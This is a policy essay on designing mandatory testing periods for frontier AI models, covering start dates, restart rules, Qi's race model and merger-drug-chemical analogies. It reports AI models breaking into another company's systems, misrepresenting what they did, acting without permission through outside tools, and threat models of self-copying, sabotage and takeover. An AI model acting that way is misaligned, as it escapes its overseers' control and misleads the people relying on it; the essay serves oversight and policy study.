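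The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not go this far. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, as saying that none of them requires companies' safety practices to meet a minimum quality standard. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are good.

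A test requirement has to specify what evaluators measure, what result a model needs, and what the developer may do once the model achieves it. Some companies already set such conditions for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reached a "High" threshold of dangerous capability before deploying it. Reaching a "Critical" threshold triggered safeguards during development, even if OpenAI did not plan to deploy the model. Such a condition can apply months before a launch.

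### Dangers that begin before release

Testing before sale works well for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. In January 2025, METR argued that AI is different, because a developer can endanger the public just by possessing a powerful model or using it in-house. Thieves could copy the weights, or employees could secretly use the model for their own ends. AI agents could also pursue goals nobody gave them, perhaps even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying themselves to outside computers. Tests in the last month before launch come too late to prevent these harms. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing internally had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

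METR considered testing before release probably necessary but not sufficient. Testing earlier would not prevent theft by itself, because someone can steal the weights once they exist, even if the developer stops using the model as soon as it fails a test. Test results would therefore have to determine how well the developer must protect the weights, as well as whether it may use the model.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026. The essay describes a company whose staff use an unreleased model to develop a more capable successor. If the successor seizes power after its release, the cause lies in the earlier stage, when a model with the wrong goals helped to build it. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be able to pass as safe, and competition will push the company to launch it. A check at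 that point could therefore fail to stop a dangerous release.

The essay argues that delaying a release also has drawbacks. While a developer holds a model back, its own staff keep using it, and everyone else has only weaker ones. The public then understands less about what is coming, and power becomes more concentrated in one company. The essay therefore recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. For models that can do nearly all AI research, it would have companies release a model publicly before using it for their own research, which reverses the usual order.

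In the earlier example, suppose staff start using the 10 April checkpoint on the day it is ready. Without any law, the public gets the finished model 40 days later, on 20 May. With a 30-day testing period that starts when evaluators get access, the gap between staff and public access grows to 56 days. To bring it back to 40, the developer would have to keep its staff from using the model until 26 April.

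The essay concedes three points in favor of delaying public release. Holding back the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces the danger in the short term. Public release also lets rivals use the model to speed up their own research, which the essay considers possibly the biggest drawback of release. And a delay might make later limits on internal use easier to achieve. The first point matters most here, because misuse by outsiders is a large part of what evaluators test for before release.

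The argument also counts against any barrier that applies only at release, including a required test. The essay lists the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the laws that could do harm in this way, though neither sets a waiting period. The argument gives legislators a reason to choose an end event earlier than release, but it doesn't support requiring passed tests instead of a fixed number of days.

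By December 2026 the group was asking for much more. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years. If that is right, a month of testing before release can do very little to reduce the risk, whichever day it starts.

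### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI has since adopted something close to what METR asked for. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three successive stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next.

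OpenAI's safeguards change as a model gains access to more systems. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Employees can later connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, so the company then depends more on the model's good behaviour and on real-time monitoring. A model that was safe in a sealed environment may not be safe with these connections, however many days evaluators tested it there.

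OpenAI has already paused work under conditions like these, without fixing the length of the pauses in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused internal activities involving its Astra model on 7 August 2026 until it met stricter security controls, and that the pause was still in force on 18 August. After a model in training got limited internet access in September through a fault in its isolation, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

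The company also wants each major training run to have a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries also use safety cases. Mowshowitz welcomes the plan and notes that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve. He would like the board and members of the technical staff to have a veto too, so that the power to stop a project does not rest with one level of management.

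All of these people work for or govern the developer, and a developer can abandon a condition it set for itself. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training or delay deployment when safety measures fell behind capabilities. Kaplan explained that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. The incentive that worried Adler therefore weakens voluntary pass marks as much as voluntary waiting periods.

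### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it would not, because the model had fallen short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

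A fixed period would not have prevented this launch. If evaluators had had access from 1 September, a 30-day period would have ended on 1 October, and OpenAI could have released the model that month with both faults. The test results stopped the release, and waiting longer would not have changed them.

It is less clear how far the case supports a legal requirement. OpenAI chose the tests, set the bar and judged the results. It may also have given up relatively little by stopping, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Altman presented the decision as a normal one about a model that would not have served users well. A developer might be less strict with a model that endangered outsiders but pleased its customers. On the other hand, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a clear lead at the time, so OpenAI held back despite having a commercial reason to hurry.

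The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also shows why a pass mark is hard to set. A new model that matches its predecessor is acceptable only if the predecessor was safe enough. If a law let each model fail up to 5% more often than the last, five releases could raise the failure rate by 28% without breaking the rule. Legislators would therefore need a fixed limit on the failure rate as well as a comparison with the previous model.

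### Qi's model of two firms racing to release

Economic theory offers another argument for test requirements. Qi analyses a game in which two firms each develop an AI system and choose when to release it. Qi concludes that a compulsory delay makes the released systems worse, while a minimum quality standard can produce the best outcome for society.

Both firms start work at time 0, and time has no particular unit. The quality of a system, *q*, depends only on how long its firm has worked on it. In the paper's worked example:

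q(t) = 1 − e^(−t)

Quality therefore rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. A system's value to customers equals its quality, q. The harm it does to society is (1 − q)², which shrinks as quality rises.

The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, called the first-mover share. Qi's example sets it at 0.7. The calculation here uses 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the firm that follows. Firms also prefer early profits to late ones, and the discount rate measures how strongly. At a rate of 0.1, a profit at time *t* is worth e^(−0.1t) times the same profit at time 0. A firm's payoff is therefore:

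payoff = e^(−0.1t) × q(t) × market share

Once a firm has lost the race, it has no reason to hurry. It keeps working until further improvement is no longer worth the delay, at about t = 2.40, when quality is 0.91. Its payoff is then about 0.29. A firm that released first at t = 0.40 would get only about 0.19, because its system would still be poor. It would therefore rather let its rival go first. The payoff from leading reaches 0.29 at about t = 0.72. After that, each firm would gain by releasing just before the other, so Qi concludes that both release at about t = 0.72, with a quality of 0.51.

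Society would do better if both firms waited. With the weight that Qi's example gives to harm, the best release date is about t = 2.64, when quality is 0.93. A law that forbade release below that quality would make both firms keep working until then. They would then release at once, since further waiting would only cost them money.

Qi's compulsory delay starts when a firm announces that its system is finished. The firm must then wait a set time before release and may not improve the system while it waits. Qi calls this quality lock-in and compares it to drug regulation, where a company cannot reformulate a medicine during review. According to the paper, both firms respond by announcing earlier, by the length of the delay. With a delay of 0.3, they would freeze their systems at time 0.42 instead of 0.72. They would still release at 0.72, but with a quality of only 0.34.

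### An error in the proof

The paper's own payoffs do not support this result. If a firm freezes its system at time *a* and releases it 0.3 later, its payoff from leading is:

e^(−0.1(a + 0.3)) × q(a) × 0.6

This is the payoff it would get without the delay, multiplied by e^(−0.03), or about 0.97. The follower's profits also arrive 0.3 later, so its payoff shrinks by the same factor. Reducing both payoffs by 3% does not change when they are equal, so firms would still freeze their systems at 0.72, and release would move to 1.02.

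Qi's appendix divides both sides by this common factor and recovers the original condition, which leaves the freeze at its original date. But it then gives the answer as that date minus the length of the delay, and nothing in the payoffs justifies the subtraction. A direct check also fails to support the earlier date. At a freeze of 0.42, leading would yield about 0.19 and following about 0.28, so each firm would rather keep working than announce.

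| Rule | System frozen | Release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Delay of 0.3, using the paper's conclusion | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Delay of 0.3, using the paper's payoffs | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Minimum quality of 0.93 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.93 |

With the freeze date corrected, a delay postpones the systems without making them worse, so it helps society only if they do more harm than good. In Qi's example with a first-mover share of 0.7, firms release so early that society loses 0.587 on the paper's scale. Qi reports that a delay of about 0.19 would nearly double the loss, to 1.144. With the correction, the same delay would reduce the loss slightly, to about 0.576, because the harm would come later.

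A real company with a launch date to meet may still have a reason to freeze a model early. In the earlier example, a developer that had to wait 30 days from final weights could keep its 20 May launch by ending training 11 days early, on 20 April. Qi's worry about rushed work is reasonable in that situation, but the cause is the fixed launch date, not the race in the game.

Even after this correction, the game cannot show the value of a testing period, because its tests find no faults and lead to no repairs. Waiting with a frozen system therefore never improves it. Qi acknowledges that a delay might do more good than harm if it screened out bad systems. In the game, more work also always makes a system safer, but GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than the model before it.

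The result for minimum standards depends on the same simplification. Because quality depends only on time, a minimum standard is equivalent to a minimum development time, as the paper points out. Requiring a quality of 0.93 is the same as banning release before time 2.64, a fixed period that starts on the first day of development. The standard does better than the delay because firms can keep improving their systems until they release them.

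The freeze also would not apply to a testing period that began at the end of base training, because developers could continue with post-training. Suppose base training ended at 0.5 in Qi's game and the period lasted 0.3. Neither firm could release before 0.8, and by then quality would have risen to 0.55. If base training ended at 0.3 instead, the period would expire at 0.6 and both firms would release at 0.72, as they would without the rule. An early start can make the period useless, but it does not lower quality in the way the paper describes.

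Under other assumptions, firms may delay release instead of racing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can cause premature release, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experience. A compulsory delay is harder to justify for a firm that is already waiting for that reason.

### How developers can rush a test

Qi concedes that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay in practice, and cites the EU's slow progress in writing technical standards for its AI Act. Defenders of a fixed period can add that even a precise standard protects the public only if evaluators have time to apply it properly. A pass mark would not have addressed the complaint in the Financial Times that OpenAI's tests had become less thorough as they became shorter.

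A hurried test can miss unsafe behavior. Suppose a model passes if it completes a series of tasks without taking some forbidden action. A model that takes the action in 3% of attempts has a 54% chance of passing a test of 20 attempts, but only a 0.2% chance of passing one of 200. The developer can also try again with another checkpoint. If each unsafe checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

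Evaluators can run short of time even after something has gone wrong. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers investigating OpenAI after the July incident first had two days on site, then two further visits, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A team testing a model before release, under a launch deadline, would face the same choice as these investigators between reading less and relying on tools it does not fully trust.

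A longer testing period does not guarantee independent testing. In November 2026 OpenAI announced assessments by four outside groups, one of which, Apollo Research, is to work inside the company for four months. That is far longer than any testing period discussed so far. But Mother Jones objects that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security, and will choose which employees the assessors can speak to. The company would therefore still control much of what they learn.

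A list of required tests also covers only the dangers its designers thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and improved both the model and its monitoring. Before restoring limited access, it replayed some earlier tasks, and the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The company concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

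A rule that let developers release a model as soon as it passed existing tests would have left no time for this work. But another 30 days of the same tests might not have revealed the failures either, since staff found them by giving the model real tasks. Evaluators also need time to go beyond the required tests.

### Combining a minimum period with required results

A law can require both a fixed number of days and passed tests. The earliest release date is then the later of A + L and T, where A is again the day working access begins, L is the length of the period, and T is the day the model passes the required tests. The table applies this to the earlier example, with access on 6 May and a 30-day period.

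| Test result | Earliest release with days only | Earliest release with tests only | Earliest release with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on 12 May | 5 June | 12 May | 5 June |
| Passes on 20 June, after repairs | 5 June | 20 June | 20 June |
| Never passes | 5 June | none | none |

If the model passes on 12 May, the developer gains nothing from the early result, so it has less reason to press evaluators to hurry. The evaluators can use the remaining 24 days to look for dangers that the required tests leave out. If they find one, the regulator needs the power to add a test before the period ends. Otherwise the developer could release the model with a known danger because it had passed every test on the original list.

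Requiring passed tests also shortens the delay caused by repairs. Under a strict restart rule, a flaw that evaluators find on day 20 and that takes five days to repair delays release by 25 days. The law could instead require the corrected model to pass the failed test and a standard set of others over at least ten days. If evaluators got access on 6 May, the developer could then release the model as early as 10 June instead of 30 June.

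The regulator should set the pass marks, the number of attempts and the rules for resubmission before testing starts. This would prevent a developer from lowering the pass marks after seeing the results, or from submitting checkpoints until one passed by luck. The regulator should also keep some test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train the model to answer them without making it safer in other situations.

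To meet METR's objection, the law could also require tests before internal use. Before staff used a checkpoint for ordinary work, the developer would spend perhaps ten days testing it for dangers that arise inside a company, such as attempts to get around monitoring. In the example, staff could start using the 10 April checkpoint on 20 April, 46 days before public release instead of 56. Unlike Anthropic's 14-day wait, this requirement would cover all ordinary work and depend on test results. The developer's own evaluators would have to do most of the testing, because outside evaluators are scarce.

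Amodei's proposals for a federal law contain several of these elements. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he wants companies to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that proved too dangerous. His 60-to-90-day wait does not delay release, so a legislator who also wanted a minimum testing period would have to add one.

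The law also has to deal with tests that produce no clear result, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6 and one of OpenAI's Astra models. A rule based only on days would let the developer release such a model when the period ends, while a strict test requirement could force the developer to wait indefinitely, even if the evaluators' methods are at fault. Legislators could allow one extension of, say, 20 business days, after which the regulator would have to approve or refuse the release and publish its reasons.

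## How much a model changes after testing begins

Even a conclusive test result applies only to the version of the model that evaluators tested. People who favour an early start event assume that the released model will be similar enough for the result to still apply, while those who favour a late one expect further training to change the result. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much the model changes between the start event and release, which researchers can measure.

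Changes to a model after testing matter more when the test results were reassuring than when they were alarming. If a checkpoint from March can break into a well-defended computer network, the model released in May probably can too, because later training is more likely to teach a model to refuse than to remove the skill. If the March checkpoint fails, the May model may still succeed, so evaluators need later tests to rule out the danger.

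### What later training adds

In its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported how much a finished base model improved through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers did not first show the model worked examples, and an automatic check rewarded correct final answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The trained model scored 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. An evaluator who tested the model at the end of base training would have measured less than a quarter of its later single-attempt score.

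DeepSeek later put the cost of turning the base model into R1 at about $294,000, or about 5% of the roughly $6 million cost of the base model. For V3.2, a model from December 2025, it reported using more than 10% as much computation for post-training as for base training.

Reinforcement learning probably works best in mathematics, because a computer can check an answer instantly. Laboratory work is harder to score, so gains there may be smaller or slower. Evaluators can predict some of the gain by giving an early model many attempts at a problem. A model that solves a problem in 3% of attempts has an 86% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning can turn such occasional successes into reliable ones. For a dangerous biological task, however, an expert might have to read all 64 answers.

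The evidence from 2026 is less direct. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 probably came mostly from post-training. OpenAI's base models have improved much faster since then, however, so base training may now account for a larger share of new capability. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models does not separate base training from post-training. Legislators can reasonably expect large changes after base training, but they have no reliable percentage to put in a law.

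Anthropic and OpenAI traced the agents' misconduct partly to reinforcement learning, which suggests that later training can also make a model's behaviour worse. A developer that trained a model after testing only to make it more useful could still make it less safe.

### Tested and released versions

A model should change less after testing begins if evaluators receive a checkpoint from late in post-training, but the checkpoint they receive often differs from the released model. Outside testers of GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 worked on pre-release snapshots, and METR had access for seven days to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. Google's outside testers worked for "a number of weeks" on a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to the technical report that miclchen quotes.

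None of the statements in that collection specifies how much the released version differed from the tested one. They show that the practice is common among developers, but not whether it has ever hidden a serious danger.

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles, and the model solved 75.7% of them. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April solved 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI told the foundation that the released model was a different one, and it also used less computing power than the preview. The early result therefore overstated the product's ability on this test. Early testing can overestimate or underestimate a model's ability, but an overestimate mainly costs the developer money, while an underestimate can endanger the public.

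Evaluators could measure such differences routinely by giving the same questions to each version. If both versions answer about half of 300 questions correctly, and the chance errors in the two scores are unrelated, a gap of less than about eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. Evaluators would need roughly 770 questions to distinguish a five-point gap from chance. Comparing the versions question by question reduces that number, because both answer the same easy and hard questions. Such a comparison would have been a fair test of OpenAI's 2025 claim that its tested checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

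### Testing the worst case

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler proposes that developers train special versions of a model to be as good as possible at one dangerous task, such as designing a novel bioweapon, and then test those versions. The results could still apply after some later training. Adler thinks companies that skip this testing underestimate the risks their models could pose.

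Adler is concerned with accuracy, but the method also bears on when testing should start. Suppose a regulator treats a score of 60 on a biology test as dangerous. In April a checkpoint scores 30, and a copy that evaluators have fine-tuned on biology scores 45. If the developer's later training raises the release candidate to 38, the April result still offers some reassurance, because evaluators have tested a stronger model that stayed below 60. If the fine-tuned copy had scored 58, even modest further training might take the release candidate to 60, and evaluators would have to test again.

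The margin is reliable only if later training is less powerful than the evaluators' fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning that greatly improved the model's general reasoning, as DeepSeek's did, could also raise the highest score that fine-tuning can produce. A fine-tuned copy of the May model might then score 65, even though a fine-tuned copy of the April checkpoint scored 45. Evaluators who start early should therefore repeat the worst-case test after any major stage of training.

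Few companies had adopted the method when Adler wrote. Only OpenAI had committed to it, and he found limited public evidence that it was following through. A commenter named Daniel, whose team had helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, said he had warned at the time that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. He said his colleagues had agreed that fine-tuning would be added. Almost three years later, he was surprised and sad that it still was not the norm.

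Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist on release day, because people keep building better scaffolding for it. Someone agreed but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test even those. Later improvements in scaffolding limit what testing before release can achieve, whenever it starts, but they do not excuse a developer from testing a stronger version that its own staff can already use.

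### When the law treats a changed model as new

Lawmakers who want evaluators to retest a changed model have to define a material change, meaning one large enough that the earlier results no longer apply to the model. Existing laws and bills mostly define something slightly different.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models under the AI Act treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pretraining run. Any later development by the same provider, before or after the model reaches the market, is part of that lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

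This is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for a model, and it spares developers from filing new paperwork for every update, but it would be a poor way to decide when test results expire. If GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were all built on one base model, they would count as one model and share a single testing period. The reinforcement learning behind R1 would have fallen far below the one-third mark even if a different company had done it. The Code of Practice separately requires signatories to update their safety report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for example through further post-training.

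The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. A base model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train would come under the bill once its developer added slightly more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. Counting later training closes a gap, but only for models near the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would still fall outside the bill. The responsible official could raise the threshold but not lower it.

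The bill would impose new duties on the developer of a model it already covers when the developer makes a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how the model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer would have to publish a report on the modified model, including the results of any such assessments, by the time it deploys the model, but would not have to wait between publishing and deploying.

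The definition is partly circular, because a developer that sees no need for an assessment can conclude that the modification is not substantial. An official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write more precise criteria. One advantage of the focus on deployment is that it can cover a powerful new tool that leaves the weights unchanged. It is less suited to a week of reinforcement learning that changes the weights but not how customers use the product, although the clause on computation appears to treat such training as a substantial modification.

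Both clauses may change. The bill grew out of a June draft that incorporated many of the frontier safety provisions in state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since revised it. She issued a section-by-section summary on 19 November, but the text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revision as the least prescriptive of three major proposals and says independent verification organisations would do the assessments.

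The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closer to restarting the testing period when a model changes. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying it with substantial modifications, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Each review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

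A developer that substantially modified its model every 45 days would have a version under review two-thirds of the time. With the extension, each review would last longer than 45 days, so reviews would overlap. The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on which modifications counted as substantial.

### Comparing restart rules

In the example used throughout, the weights were final on 1 May, and a 30-day period starting that day ended on 31 May. Suppose the developer retrains the model and finishes on 15 May. If any change to the weights restarts the period, the first permitted release moves from 31 May to 14 June. Fingerprints of the weights make this rule easy to enforce, but the rule gives developers a reason to leave small faults in place.

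A law could instead restart the period only if the developer adds more than, say, 10% of the original training computation, or only if the model gains more than five points on an agreed index of capability. A graduated rule would combine these limits, requiring another 30 days after a change that passed either limit and ten days after any smaller change. The developer could release the model once both the original period and the new one had ended.

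The table applies these rules to four changes, each completed on 15 May.

| Change | Any change restarts | More than 10% added computation | Gain of more than five points | Graduated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting correction, with almost no computation and no gain | 14 June | 31 May | 31 May | 31 May |
| Fine-tuning that weakens refusals, with almost no computation and no gain | 14 June | 31 May | 31 May | 31 May |
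| Reinforcement learning, with 5% more computation and a gain of eight points | 14 June | 31 May | 14 June | 14 June |
| More base training, with 15% more computation and a gain of two points | 14 June | 14 June | 31 May | 14 June |

Computation is easy to record but a bad guide to how much a model has changed. A 10% limit would have missed the training that produced R1. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* describes studies in which researchers bypassed a model's safety mechanisms by training it on a few harmful examples, for as little as $200. A developer would be unlikely to do this on purpose, but ordinary fine-tuning could weaken refusals by accident, and no realistic limit on computation would catch it.

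Restarting the testing period when a model's measured capability rises by a set amount fits the purpose of testing more closely. But evaluators would have to test the changed model before anyone knew whether the period restarts, and small gains are hard to distinguish from chance. A capability limit would also miss a model that knows no more than before but refuses fewer dangerous questions. The law would need a second limit for behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

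The graduated rule gives the model with weaker refusals the same date as the formatting correction, but it guarantees evaluators ten days with the changed weights. Under a rule based only on computation or capability, the developer could make the same change on 30 May and release the model the next day. The ten days cause no delay if the developer finishes a small change by 21 May. A small change on 28 May would move the release to 7 June, whereas restarting the full period after any change would move it to 27 June. Developers could keep making minor repairs while evaluators worked, but would have to stop ten days before launch.

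Ten days is enough only if the evaluators know what to test. They would need to repeat the main tests of dangerous capabilities and refusals, then test whatever the change was meant to affect. The developer should have to describe the change and supply the previous version for comparison. If the two versions behaved very differently, evaluators could then ask the regulator for the full 30 days, regardless of the computation records.

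Repairs to a model already on the market need different treatment. If users find a way around a released model's safeguards, a ten-day wait before the repair leaves the faulty version in use for ten more days. A law could let the developer install an urgent repair immediately and have evaluators test it afterwards, provided the developer could restore the old version. To prevent misuse, the exception should cover only changes that restrict what the model does, and the developer should have to report each change the same day.

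### Models that keep learning after release

A rule that restarts the testing period after any change would permanently bar a model that updates its own weights while customers use it, but exempting all updates would let the product become very different from the version evaluators tested.

The developer could separate the copy that learns from the copy that customers use. Once a month, it would save a snapshot of the learning copy and give it to evaluators for ten days before installing it for customers. A snapshot saved on day 0 would reach customers on day 10 and stay in use until day 40, when the snapshot from day 30 replaced it. Customers would therefore use a version between 10 and 40 days old. That delay may be acceptable for a writing assistant, but it would defeat the purpose of a system meant to learn a company's procedures within an afternoon.

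If a model learns faster, evaluators would have to test how it learns as well as what it can do at the start. They could give a copy several weeks of simulated work, including attempts by users to teach it harmful habits, and measure how much its behaviour changed. After release, the developer could run a fixed set of tests every night and restore the previous version if the results passed an agreed limit.

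To catch gradual change, evaluators should compare the nightly results with those of the last fully tested version. A model that gained half a point a week on a capability index would then exceed a five-point limit in the eleventh week, and the developer would have to submit it for testing again.

If the model learns separately for each customer, there could be thousands of versions, and evaluators could examine only a sample. They might concentrate on the versions that had changed most or had access to the most sensitive systems. Some products also learn by saving notes that the model reads later, which changes its behaviour but not its weights or fingerprint. Evaluators would need to test such a model with a realistic store of notes, because they would learn little about how it behaves after six months of work by testing it with the empty store it has on launch day.

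## How an outsider could establish the start date

To enforce a 30-day testing period, a regulator has to prove which day it began. Suppose the period legally begins when a model's weights are final, and a developer releases the model on 31 May. The release was lawful if the weights were final on 1 May, but three days early if they were final on 4 May. Nearly all the evidence of which date is correct is on the developer's own computers.

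Older US laws on mergers, new drugs and new chemicals make a company wait while an authority examines its plans, which raises the same problem of establishing when the period began. An AI law could partly copy the ways these laws fix the first day.

### How merger, drug and chemical laws fix the first day

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and then wait. Under section 18a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the wait begins on the day the two agencies receive completed notifications from both companies. It normally ends on the 30th day after that, or the 15th for a cash offer made directly to shareholders. A company that cannot complete its notification can still start the wait by sending what it has and explaining why the rest is missing.

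Detailed rules leave little room for dispute about the start date. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Running of time*, a filing that arrives after 5 p.m. Eastern Time counts as received on the next business day. If the companies file on different days, the later date counts. If a filing breaks the rules, the agencies tell the company what is wrong, and the date of receipt becomes the day they receive a corrected version.

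The agencies also put the date in writing. The FTC sends companies a "Waiting Period Letter" and warns them not to assume the period has started until they receive it, even if they already have a transaction number. In 2024 a lawyer asked whether a period could start on 23 February, when the client sent its documents, even though the filing fee didn't arrive until 29 February. Musick (2024), a member of the FTC's staff, replied that the period "cannot begin retroactively" and that the fee is part of the filing. The client hoped to close the deal in March, but a standard 30-day period starting on 29 February would have run until Monday 1 April, because the 30th day was a Saturday.

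Either agency can ask for more information before the 30 days are over. It can then extend the wait until 30 days after it receives the answers, and only a court can extend it further. In an example from the regulation, the agencies question both companies on day 26, one company answers on day 35 and the other on day 44, and the period ends on day 74. The statute sets a fine of up to $10,000 per day of violation. Inflation adjustments had raised the maximum to $53,088 by July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk's note *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR*.

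Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it sends an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency clears it sooner or imposes a "clinical hold", an order that delays the trial. The FDA must tell the company in writing which day it received the application.

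A hold can last much longer than the original 30 days. According to the FDA staff manual *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the agency should reply within 30 days to a company that answers every objection, but the company cannot begin the trial until the agency agrees. If the answer is incomplete, the FDA should tell the company within 14 days that the new 30-day count will not start. The regulation on the waiting period does not provide for a fine. The FDA's immediate remedy is the hold, which it can also use to suspend a trial under way.

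Manufacturers of new chemicals wait longest, because the U.S. Code's *Toxic Substances Control* (2016) requires them to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before production. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the period starts when the EPA receives a complete notice. EPA staff typically spend two or three days screening each notice, and the period does not start if a signature or test data are missing.

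If the EPA later finds a gap in the notice, it can declare the notice incomplete, and the count restarts at day 1 when the company submits a complete one. The company has ten days to object. If the EPA then accepts that the notice was complete all along, the count resumes where it stopped. The agency may also treat a notice containing materially false statements as incomplete from the day the company submitted it, which can cancel all the days already counted.

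| | Merger review | New-drug trials | New chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start event | Both agencies receive the required filings | FDA receives the application | EPA receives a complete notice |
| Length | Usually 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Incomplete filing | New date of receipt after correction, unless the company explains the gaps | FDA can impose a hold | No start, or a restart at day 1 |
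| Extension | Up to 30 days after requested information arrives, then only by a court | Until FDA lifts the hold | Up to 90 more days in total |
| If the authority does nothing | Company may proceed | Company may proceed | Company must keep waiting |
| Penalty | Up to $53,088 a day | No fine in this regulation | No fine in this section; the act sets penalties elsewhere |

### What an AI law can copy

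In all three fields, the count runs from the authority's receipt of a filing, so the FTC does not need to find out when two chief executives agreed to a deal, nor the EPA when a chemist first made a compound. A company that files late only delays the end of its own waiting period. If it claims to have waited long enough, it can be asked to produce the authority's letter, which is much easier than asking the authority to reconstruct events inside the company.

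An AI law could work the same way. The developer would file the fingerprint of its release candidate and could not release the model until the regulator confirmed a start date in writing. But the comparison with the older laws fails in several ways.

The filing has to identify the model's exact weights because a developer can change a model the day after filing, whereas a chemical keeps its structure after the manufacturer describes it to the EPA. The start date also has to depend on working access, because AI evaluators need a running model with adequate usage limits, while FTC staff can begin reading documents as soon as they arrive. The regulator could adapt the rule that the later of two merger filings counts. The developer and the lead evaluator would each confirm that access works, and the regulator would use the later date. A short deadline for confirming would prevent a silent evaluator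 from delaying the start.

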